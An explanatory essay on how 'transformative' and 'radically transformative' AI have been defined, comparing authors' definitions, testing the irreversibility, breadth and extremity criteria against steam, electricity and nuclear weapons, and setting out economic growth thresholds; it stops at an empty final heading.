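# Transformative and radically transformative AI: how the stages are defined and what risks are assigned to them

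## What do the two terms mean, and why was a second one needed?

Transformative AI is AI that could change most important aspects of life in a practically irreversible way, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI is transformative AI whose effects could match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone drew this distinction in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) because AI policy researchers were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. A later version of the paper added a lower level, narrowly transformative AI, for systems that could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare, without changing most of society.

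Both terms classify AI by its effects on society, regardless of how closely it resembles a human mind or whether the change is welcome. Electricity, for example, was transformative, and few people would want to undo the changes it brought.

Electricity is the benchmark for transformative AI because economists class it as a general purpose technology, meaning that it spreads through most of the economy, has many uses and spurs invention in other fields. Steam engines, semiconductors and computers are other common examples. The benchmark for radical transformation is a production revolution, of which there have been only two. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled societies. The industrial revolution brought mechanised manufacturing, factories and unprecedented growth in population and living standards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity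 changed daily life but did not alter the nature of civilisation as farming had, and does not appear to have produced a jump in human well-being like the one that came with industrialisation.

Older terms for advanced AI describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* defines it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys about the future of AI, is usually defined in terms of work. One definition requires a system to match or outperform the typical person in most professions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

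Two terms for risk also recur in this literature. Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would endanger billions of people. Existential risks are the subset from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American opinion, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used a lower threshold, asking respondents about any "global risk" that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population.

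### Karnofsky's two definitions

The definition of "transformative AI" that later authors quote most often began as a way to help decide what to fund. It comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. To judge how important a cause might be, Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history had been and whether anything in the field concerned could compare. He thought the answer was no for most fields but might be yes for AI. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change in civilisation "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution.

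Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement. He therefore added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
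- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The word "could" makes the detailed definition partly a test of ability, whereas the rough definition is entirely about impact. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside AI systems able to replace them, and might make faster progress that way. He specified unaided research only to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. Similarly, systems that are able to do the work meet the condition about jobs even if employers have not yet adopted them.

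The jobs condition is also the only one that an observer could check without first deciding what counts as a revolution, because the conditions about research and AI-centred technology both include a comparison with past revolutions. The research condition is harder still to check, since nobody could be sure that AI had met it until the transition was far enough along for people to agree on its cause. Karnofsky did not claim that either definition strictly implied the other, but he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. He used the detailed one for his forecasts.

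Karnofsky argued that a new term was needed because AGI, high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence were all too restrictive. A system that fits any of them would probably satisfy the jobs condition and so count as transformative, but AI could also remake the world by outperforming people in a few domains while lacking many ordinary human abilities. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and thereby speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is a leap in surveillance, if AI removed most of the labour of interpreting large amounts of data, though he was less sure about this example and said it would depend on the details.

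Karnofsky wanted to include such cases for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years also relied on there being many routes to it, some of which would not require replicating most of what human brains do. Because "transformative AI" in this sense covers more possibilities than AGI, a forecast for it should be at least as early as one for AGI.

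### One word, several magnitudes

Within three years, other authors had adopted the term and changed its definition. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda on how humanity should manage the transition to advanced AI, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power." In a footnote, Dafoe wrote that people used "transformative" for anything from the mundane reorganisation of industries to impacts on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that he meant something in between.

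Dafoe deliberately chose a definition in the middle. He acknowledged that a broader concept may distract researchers from AI's largest effects, but it also lets them learn from the wider discussion of AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutions. He also argued for breadth because large changes can have unimpressive beginnings. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. This is a reasonable case for watching a wide range of developments, but it is less helpful to a forecaster deciding what to count. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that the definition is circular because it uses "radical" to explain "transformative" without explaining "radical". Dafoe also went beyond his middle definition in the same passage, writing that AI this century is likely to be "sufficiently transformative" to bring about a transition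 of the size Karnofsky had described.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, used the term differently. He placed AI systems on a continuum from narrow AI, such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, to superintelligent general AI. Transformative AI sits between them, closer to the general end, because it can go beyond a single narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Although Horowitz cites a talk by Dafoe, his definition doesn't mention effects on society. It would therefore include a versatile system that changed very little and exclude narrow AI, however large its effects. Horowitz thought the effects of narrow AI could be considerable. He compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and his article is about how narrow applications could shift military power between states. In Gruetzemacher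 and Whittlestone's terms, some of what he called narrow AI could be transformative.

Zhang and Dafoe's January 2019 survey report returns to the earlier comparison, describing transformative AI as advanced systems whose long-term impacts may be "as profound as the industrial revolution." The phrase appears near the end, in a description of the research centre that published the report, so it was probably not meant as a careful definition. Still, it differs from the intermediate magnitude that Dafoe, who directed the centre, had settled on only five months earlier.

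Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the organisation's definition misunderstood it, unless they already knew its work. He blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that Horowitz attributes to Klaus Schwab, then head of the World Economic Forum. The phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition, but in Muehlhauser's experience people who use it typically mean a much smaller change. Calling the change a fourth industrial revolution places it in a series with the second and third, and Muehlhauser argued that neither of those came close to the first. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the second or third, the Black Death or the two world wars. His claim about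 readers rests on his organisation's experience, not a survey, but the variety of published definitions makes it plausible.

The term's meaning has continued to shift since then. Open Philanthropy kept the comparison with the two revolutions in its glossary, but in a 2024 reading list its staff introduced transformative AI in terms of ability, as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence. Economists have described it both by ability and by effect. The publisher's description of Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* opens with machines that think as well as humans or better. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the same three economists approach the subject through nine "Grand Challenges", including growth, income distribution and safety risks. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define the technology by a several-fold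 rise in productivity growth.

### The same word, one level apart

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used "transformative" for the smaller change and coined "radically transformative" for the larger one, rather than asking everyone to return to Karnofsky's meaning. They did this partly for clarity and partly because they believed policy researchers were neglecting changes on the scale of electricity, which could be severe and lasting without amounting to a new industrial revolution. The later version of their paper adds the practical point that many people think radically transformative AI is centuries away or impossible, and that the lower level gives them something they can take seriously.

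This terminology conflicts directly with the earlier usage. What Karnofsky called transformative AI is roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative AI. The second industrial revolution, the age of electricity and the internal combustion engine, was one of those that Muehlhauser found much smaller than the first. The reading of "transformative" he wanted to correct is therefore close to the meaning Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave the word in the same year.

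| Author | What makes AI "transformative" | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | It brings about a historic transition | Agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger |
| Dafoe, 2018 | It could radically change welfare, wealth or power | Between a reorganised industry and a revolution |
| Horowitz, 2018 | It goes beyond one narrow task but is not superintelligent | None given |
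| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | Its long-term impacts may be profound | Industrial revolution |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019 | It changes society as a general purpose technology does | Electricity |

The conflicting definitions matter most when people forecast dates. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything that will happen. Both expect that by 2030 AI will have changed work, schooling and medicine as thoroughly as electricity did, and that by 2042 it will have brought a change as large as the industrial revolution. A journalist asks each of them when transformative AI will arrive. The one who uses Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition says 2030, the one who uses Karnofsky's says 2042, and the journalist reports a 12-year disagreement. Conversely, if two forecasters used different definitions and both answered 2035, they would seem to agree while expecting very different futures.

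Two people who share Karnofsky's meaning can still disagree about whether to date the change from when it happens or from when it becomes nearly inevitable. Muehlhauser noted that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. He similarly claimed that AI developments in the next few decades might more or less lock in a change of that size, though the change itself could come later.

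Not every gap between forecasts should be explained this way. In the survey by Zhang and Dafoe, the median American gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, while AI researchers in an earlier survey had put the 50% mark at 2061. The public was asked about machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and the researchers about machines better than all humans at all tasks. *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on this question in the Center for the Governance of AI's report, nevertheless doubts that wording explains the gap, because the gap is so large and a pilot survey with another definition also produced early dates. The pilot is weaker evidence than it seems, because its definition required only the intelligence of an average human and so didn't test how the public would answer under the researchers' stricter standard.

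## How are the levels of transformative AI told apart?

In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), the version of their paper published in *Futures*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort AI into three levels by the change it could cause. They consider whether the change could be undone, how much of life it would reach, and how large it would be. They describe these as properties of a change, not as steps in a procedure, but a reader can apply them as three tests in that order.

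At every level, a change must be practically irreversible to count as transformative, however many people it affects. This means that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. For example, a country could physically give up electricity, but so much of how people live, work and communicate depends on it that nobody can seriously imagine the attempt. The idea comes from Verbruggen (2013). *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* judges reversibility by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything could substitute for what was lost. It treats reversibility as a matter of degree, with complete irreversibility at the far end. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set their cut-off where going back is out of the question in practice.

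Breadth is how many aspects of life and society a change reaches. If an irreversible change stays mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education, the AI that causes it is narrowly transformative. If the change reaches most important aspects of life, the AI is transformative. The sign of this is a rise in productivity across the whole economy, not just in the industry that makes the technology.

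Extremity is how large a change is relative to the time it takes. AI is radically transformative if its effects are broad and also extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being. To illustrate such a shift, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted data from 1700 to 2000 for four of the measures that Muehlhauser had charted: war-making capacity, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty and the share living in a democracy. Only the industrial revolution changed the course of all four.

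| Level | Irreversible | Broad | Extreme | Historical analogue | Suggested AI examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Yes | No | Not part of the definition | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | Facial recognition for surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Yes | Yes | No | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Learning algorithms in use across most of society |
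| Radically transformative | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do essentially all economically relevant work |

The systems in the last row could be a single human-level intelligence or many separate services that together cover all the work.

All three definitions cover AI with the *potential* to cause such a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this wording so that people could use the terms before the outcome is known. A system can therefore be transformative while daily life goes on much as before. The wording also makes every classification a hypothesis, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that a technology they place on one level may turn out to belong on a higher or lower one.

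Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar division in two steps. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology and could become a "revolutionary technology" if it replaces human labour in most domains. He again compares the second step most closely to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His division has no equivalent of the narrow level.

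### What changed after the 2019 draft

The 2019 draft had only the upper two levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already regarded irreversibility, or lock-in, as the most critical feature of transformative change, but they set the level by generality, fundamentality and extremity. They later called generality "breadth". They dropped fundamentality, which is how basic the altered parts of life are, from the published version. This seems to make little difference, since a change in the basics of how most people live would almost always count as extreme.

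The new bottom level made more of a difference. The draft classes nuclear weapons as transformative, alongside electricity, while the published paper uses them as the standard example of narrow transformation. A scheme with only two levels had to either class nuclear weapons as transformative or leave them out, and it would have been odd to omit the technology that reshaped relations between the great powers. The extra level keeps them in the scheme and reserves "transformative" for technologies that spread through the whole economy. Because the same technology can have a different label in each version, it matters which version is cited.

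### Nuclear weapons, electricity and steam

Nuclear weapons are said to pass the irreversibility test because their use in 1945 permanently changed how great powers weigh the consequences of war. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give reason to doubt this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of the bomb's development and spread that draws on its designers' recollections. They concluded that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, that knowledge would die out and nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". A state that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes a weapons programme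 as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings that governments could take apart.

Taken literally, the definition may exclude nuclear weapons. If every nuclear state wanted to disarm and kept at it for two generations, they would be a motivated group undoing the change. But no such group exists or seems likely to form. Even after disarmament, people would still know that the bomb is possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1940, and the fear that a rival might rebuild first would still affect how states behave. So nuclear weapons meet the definition if "practically" takes politics into account.

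Nuclear technology clearly fails the breadth test as applied in the paper, because it changed warfare, international politics and part of the energy supply but did not change most of daily life.

Electricity, the benchmark for the middle level, brought change that was irreversible and broad but not extreme.

Steam power is much harder to place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the steam engine as a general purpose technology, which would put it at the same level as electricity. They also write that steam began the industrial revolution once people applied it to factories and railways, which would put it one level higher. In the draft, they leave open why steam caused change on a different scale from electricity.

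It may not have done. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He used growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. For stationary steam engines the calculation has two parts:

- *More steam power per worker.* Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and the income earned by steam engines was 1.2% of GDP. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year.
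- *Cheaper steam power.* Over the same 20 years, the fall in the cost of running an engine saved the economy about 1.2% of GDP, which is another 0.06 points a year.

That makes 0.12 percentage points a year. Railways added 0.26, so steam technology as a whole contributed 0.38 points a year at its peak, compared with 0.01 from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830.

Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830, and steam did very little for productivity in that period. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, yet in 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. The early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills only after a better boiler became available in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a typical Lancashire mill fell from about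 £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on growth at about 80 years. The comparable delay for electricity in the United States was about 40 years.

Crafts's estimates exclude spillovers, such as the gains when steam power let factories cluster together. He thought these were negligible before 1850 and perhaps important afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect larger but also later. Growth accounting also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Still, Crafts concluded that basing an account of 19th-century British growth mainly on steam is "surely misconceived", which suggests that steam belongs in the same category as electricity.

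The history of steam also shows why the definitions refer to potential. In 1800, Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power. Someone who judged steam by what it had done so far would have wrongly called it narrow at best.

### Surveillance, language models and automated research

AI surveillance is one of the paper's examples of narrow transformation. Widespread facial recognition could permanently change what a state can know about its citizens and how its police work. Whether the change is irreversible depends on who wants to reverse it. A parliament can ban the cameras as long as it still has the power to do so, but a government that uses them to find and arrest everyone who might vote for a ban can prevent the change from being reversed. The change would then also extend well beyond policing, because it would affect what people say, whom they meet and what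 they dare to publish.

Language models are a candidate for the middle level, but the irreversibility test is hard to pass. A company that starts using a chatbot in January can drop it in June. Electricity became irreversible because people redesigned factories and homes around it. They would have to redesign schools, hospitals and offices around language models in the same way before those became irreversible too.

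The breadth test depends on whether language models are a general purpose technology. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare such technologies with the light bulb. Output per hour grew faster while people were adopting light bulbs, then returned to its old growth rate, at a higher level, once everyone had them. A general purpose technology affects growth for longer because it keeps leading to further inventions. A few years of faster productivity growth could come from either kind of technology, which makes the authors' indicator harder to interpret than they suggest. In September 2025, Baily and colleagues still considered generative AI's future effect on productivity uncertain. Three months later, Kishtainy (2025) wrote in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that AI might rival steam, electricity and computing, but that, judging by history,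 its full economic effect would probably take time.

AI that automates research is at least transformative, because the definitions refer to the breadth of the change AI causes, not to how widely people use it. Research is one sector and employs a small part of the workforce, but its results affect many other sectors. A system that designs better batteries, drugs and crops changes transport, medicine and farming even if no driver, doctor or farmer ever uses it.

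AI that automates research may well be radically transformative. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the first industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than a quick jump in productivity. If that is right, automated research resembles the industrial revolution more closely than any engine does. Karnofsky's detailed definition also includes AI that could do the work of scientists as one route to a transition of that size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a much more capable system as their example of radically transformative AI, one that can do essentially all economically relevant work. But they say only that this may be *sufficient* for radical transformation, so a system that does less could also qualify.

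### Has any one technology caused a production revolution?

Radically transformative AI must be able to bring about a change that perhaps no technology has ever brought about by itself. Steam was the obvious candidate for the industrial revolution, but its contribution came too late and was too small. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that productivity in England began to grow in 1600, more than a century and a half before Watt's patent. It grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They also find that much of the rise in output growth during the industrial revolution came from the declining importance of land in production, not from faster productivity growth. Muehlhauser, who assembled the measures behind the extremity test, assumes for convenience in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that the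 industrial revolution caused the gains that followed it, but adds that this is "quite plausibly wrong".

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI, too, is a cluster of technologies rather than a single one. Historians already explain major transformations by such clusters. The economist Robert Ayres, whom they cite, counts five technological transformations since 1770 and links each to a group of inventions. The first two, the large-scale use of coal and then the application of steam to textiles and railways, make up the first industrial revolution.

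The reply works for AI as a whole field, but less well for the definition, which covers "any AI technology or application". If a production revolution requires a cluster of technologies, it makes sense to ask whether AI in general is radically transformative, but perhaps not whether a particular model is. Automated research would be the exception, because a single system that could invent the rest of the cluster could qualify on its own.

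Another difficulty with the agricultural revolution is that it may have been too slow to count as extreme. If extremity is the size of a change relative to how long it takes, a very slow change shouldn't score highly, however large it is. *Human-Plant Coevolution*, a modelling paper on the origins of farming, says recent archaeology suggests that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticating them, and that the traits of domestic crops may then have taken thousands more to become fixed. The dating isn't settled. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, describes a debate between a fast, local model and a slow, dispersed one, in which the weight of opinion has shifted back and forth since Darwin. But if the slow model is right, the agricultural revolution, one of the two benchmarks for extremity, brought less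 change in any given century than electricity did.

One solution is to compare a change with what was normal in its own era. Human life had changed so little before farming that even a transition lasting thousands of years would stand out. This reading seems sensible, but it makes it harder to measure how extreme a change is. Muehlhauser's data series begins in 1000 BCE, long after farming began, so it can't be used to compare the agricultural revolution with what came before. A radical change could also lower the measures of well-being. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life declined noticeably as agriculture spread, with more people living under strict hierarchies and in slavery.

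### Narrow applications with extreme effects

The scheme has three levels, although breadth and extremity are separate ideas that could combine in four ways. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain in a note that this is because they treat the two as varying together. They divide broad changes into a moderate and an extreme level, and put all narrow changes in a single level.

Suppose one AI system permanently changes how schools teach, and another can locate every nuclear submarine at sea, so that a country could destroy its rival's weapons without fear of retaliation. Both systems are narrowly transformative, because each mainly affects one domain and the change would be hard to undo. Both rank below a technology like the internal combustion engine. A government that used the levels to set its priorities would make the serious mistake of treating the two systems alike.

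The natural defence is that extreme effects rarely stay in one domain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone come close to making this argument when they concede that surveillance could have much wider effects than they suggest if it produced a lasting authoritarian regime, and that autonomous weapons could too if they led to an unprecedented war between great powers. On this view, the submarine-finding system isn't narrow, because the war it makes possible would affect everyone.

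But the same argument applies to nuclear weapons. They have had the potential to cause such a war for decades, and the definitions are about potential. If a potential war counts, nuclear weapons are broad and extreme, so the standard example of narrow transformation belongs on the top level. If only changes that have already happened count, nuclear weapons stay where they are, but the definitions can no longer rely on potential, which they needed for AI. This seems to be the most serious fault in the scheme, because it affects the technologies that people most want to classify correctly.

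*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping the two comparisons separate. It compares AI with nuclear technology when discussing risk, because the harm could be irreversible and global, and with the industrial revolution when discussing the reorganisation of work and the economy. It also treats AI as a continuation of personal computing, the internet and mobile phones. Under this approach, a system can be very dangerous without being economically important, but there is no longer a single scale for ranking systems.

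A smaller fix would be to keep the three levels and state breadth and extremity separately whenever they differ. The submarine-finding system would then be "narrow and extreme", and the change in schools "narrow and moderate". This fits the original paper, in which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask people to be more explicit about these dimensions when they discuss AI's effects.

### Reversible for whom?

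Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a program's decisions, as when hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men. It is among the most widely discussed harms of AI, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say in another note that it does not count as transformative change because people can reverse it. An employer that discovers the problem can retrain the software or stop using it.

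The people whom the software turned down may see this differently. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that no change is reversible or irreversible in itself, but only for some party, which could be one person or all of humanity. In their definition a change is irreversible for a party when three things are true:

- The effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer.
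- The party lacks the means to undo them and can't acquire those means.
- The change destroys something the party has reason to think nothing can replace, or creates something without an equivalent.

Pols and Romijn give as one example the 99-year leases on farmland that the government of Tanzania granted to foreign investors. The country will still exist when the leases expire, but the farmers who worked the land will have died. Pols and Romijn call such a change *locally* irreversible and argue that, other things being equal, policymakers should take it as seriously as any other permanent change.

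Suppose a court uses biased software to decide who gets parole. The software wrongly rates a prisoner as dangerous, and he serves three more years, during which his mother dies. The state can replace the software in an afternoon, but it can't give him back those years. By the relational definition, the harm is irreversible for him, and if the software affected thousands of people from the same neighbourhoods, it may be irreversible for a community as well.

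Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still have a good reason to draw the line where they do. Almost every policy permanently harms someone, so if irreversibility for one person were enough, nearly every technology would be transformative and the word would be useless. Pols and Romijn likewise require that a definition not make every change irreversible. A classification of changes to society has to be based on what society as a whole can undo. Excluding bias is therefore defensible, provided nobody takes the exclusion to mean that the harm is minor or temporary for the people it affects.

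It is also defensible only while somebody is still able and willing to correct the bias. If banks, employers and courts all relied on the same flawed scores, and each new system learned from the decisions of the last, correcting the scores could eventually become so hard that the bias would pass the test it now fails.

Whether a change is irreversible depends on the tools that groups have to undo it, and AI is one of those tools. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI might also undo changes that once seemed permanent, such as the inequalities left by colonial rule, though they add that it could deepen those inequalities.

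### How much depends on politics?

The same cameras can support a traffic department or a police state. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that the effects of AI surveillance depend more on politics than the effects of their other examples do. If so, it's not obvious that the technology itself has a level.

In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue from the history of atomic technology that when and where a technology appears greatly influences its effect on society. The United States built the first atomic bombs during a world war and used one within a month of the first test. If physicists had discovered fission ten years earlier, or in a calmer decade, another country might have built the bomb first, and it might have affected relations between states differently. Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose pairing each scenario for how AI develops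 with a scenario for the kind of world it develops in.

The best defence of this classification is again the word "potential". To classify surveillance as narrowly transformative, one only has to show that it could cause an irreversible change in policing, without predicting which governments will allow it. The effects of other technologies depend on politics too. Kishtainy expects the economic effect of AI to depend on how firms organise themselves and on government policy, as well as on the technology.

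Classifying AI by its potential to transform society is difficult because almost anything has that potential under some government. If the test is what AI could do under the worst imaginable government, surveillance belongs on a higher level than the paper gives it. If the test is what AI would do under existing governments, the level differs between countries. A classification is more useful when it states the political conditions it assumes. For example, "narrowly transformative where courts can still limit the police, and possibly much more where they can't" is longer than a single label, but policymakers can see from it what to protect.

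### A forecast from 2021

In 2021, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ended the published paper by saying it was plausible that transformative AI would arise over the next decade. They named two technologies that might bring it about. One was scaled language models, which are made more capable by training larger versions on more data. The other was advanced offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from records of past decisions without having to experiment in the real world. For example, a hospital could use it to learn treatment policies from old patient files without trying out bad treatments on new patients. They warned that nations weren't prepared, and that without dramatic action from policymakers the consequences could be severe for much of the world's population.

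The forecast is about the middle level, change on the scale of electricity, so it is far less bold than a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. It is also hard to score, because "plausible" isn't a probability and a decade without transformative AI wouldn't prove the forecast wrong. The choice of language models looks good in hindsight, since by 2025 Baily and colleagues were testing generative AI against the marks of a general purpose technology.

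The definition also leaves it unclear when AI becomes transformative. If AI only needs the *potential* to cause broad and irreversible change, the language models of 2021 may already have qualified, and the forecast may have come true before *Futures* published it. If society must actually have changed, the forecast could still come true as late as about 2031.

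## How large a change counts as radical, and how far had AI got by late 2026?

What AI systems can do is evidence of AI's potential, while figures on output, work and use are evidence of actual change. By late 2026, a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but output per hour in American business was growing at about 2% a year, an ordinary rate. The implications for each level depend on how large a change that level requires.

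### The size of the industrial revolution

Muehlhauser's long-run data give the most concrete picture of a radical change. Average life expectancy worldwide may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and its peak since then is about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, which falls far short of this standard even though most people would call such a cure a medical revolution.

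The industrial revolution brought enormous change, but gradually. GDP per person grew about 22-fold between 1850 and 2000, an average of only 2.1% a year. This was radical because growth had been close to zero for thousands of years and the new rate lasted for generations. The revolution began in Britain around 1760, but most of the measures turned upward only between 1800 and 1880, so someone watching them in 1790 would have seen nothing unusual.

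GDP can miss other changes entirely. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, though European powers by then directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Someone waiting for world GDP to accelerate would have missed this huge shift in power. One reader replied that Europe's own GDP was already remarkable by 1700, in which case regional figures would have shown the change. Muehlhauser's measures also have a gap, because he found no long-run data on happiness or social life. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he doubts that happiness improved as dramatically as the things he could measure.

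Muehlhauser also looked for a radical change for the worse in recorded history and found none. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed almost 10% of the world's population, but neither had a lasting effect on his measures. He would begin to worry seriously if 15% of the population died within three decades, which was about 1.1 billion people when he wrote in 2017. He admits that the 15% figure, roughly four times the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 flu, is somewhat arbitrary. He adds that a global authoritarian regime could do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

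### Growth thresholds

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't say how large the economy-wide rise in productivity, or "productivity bonus", must be for AI to reach the middle level. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth at its peak, which gives a rough idea.

By that standard, even a cautious forecast for AI is on the scale of a general purpose technology. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, models three paths for the US economy to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest path, AI adds a little less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. GDP is 8.3% higher in the substantial path and 32% higher in the extreme one, where it is growing at 15% a year.

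Thresholds for the radical level are higher still. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense and quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Ten times the recent rate of 2–3% is 20–30%, so Cotra set the threshold at AI that would make the world economy grow that fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Her colleague Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) used the top of that range, defining explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

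These rates are easier to compare as doubling times, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. The doubling time is ln(2) / ln(1 + growth rate), so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Where the rate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1% | 33 years | US output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 |
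| 3% | 23 years | Typical recent growth of the world economy |
| 15% | 5 years | Extreme scenario for 2030 in Korinek and colleagues |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Lower end of Cotra's threshold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold |

If the economy grew 30% a year and the population stayed steady, income per person would rise as much in less than nine years as it did in the whole of the 20th century. Even the extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, falls short of Cotra's threshold.

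I think of these thresholds as sufficient for radical change but not necessary.

The definition requires only that the measures of human progress shift as they did after 1800. If the world economy grew at 6% a year for 50 years, it would become 18 times as large. That is close to the gain in income per person between 1850 and 2000, in a third of the time. Historians would surely call that radical, even though annual growth would be far below 20%.

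Davidson considered whether 30% growth was believable. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it isn't. But growth in world output has sped up over the past 10,000 years. It first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each tenfold step took much less time than the one before, and a naive extrapolation puts the next, to 30%, within decades. In the best survey Davidson could find, every economist gave a 90% chance that growth per person would average below 5% to 2100. But they rated their own expertise at only about six out of ten, and nobody had prompted them to think about advanced AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

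### How much of the work?

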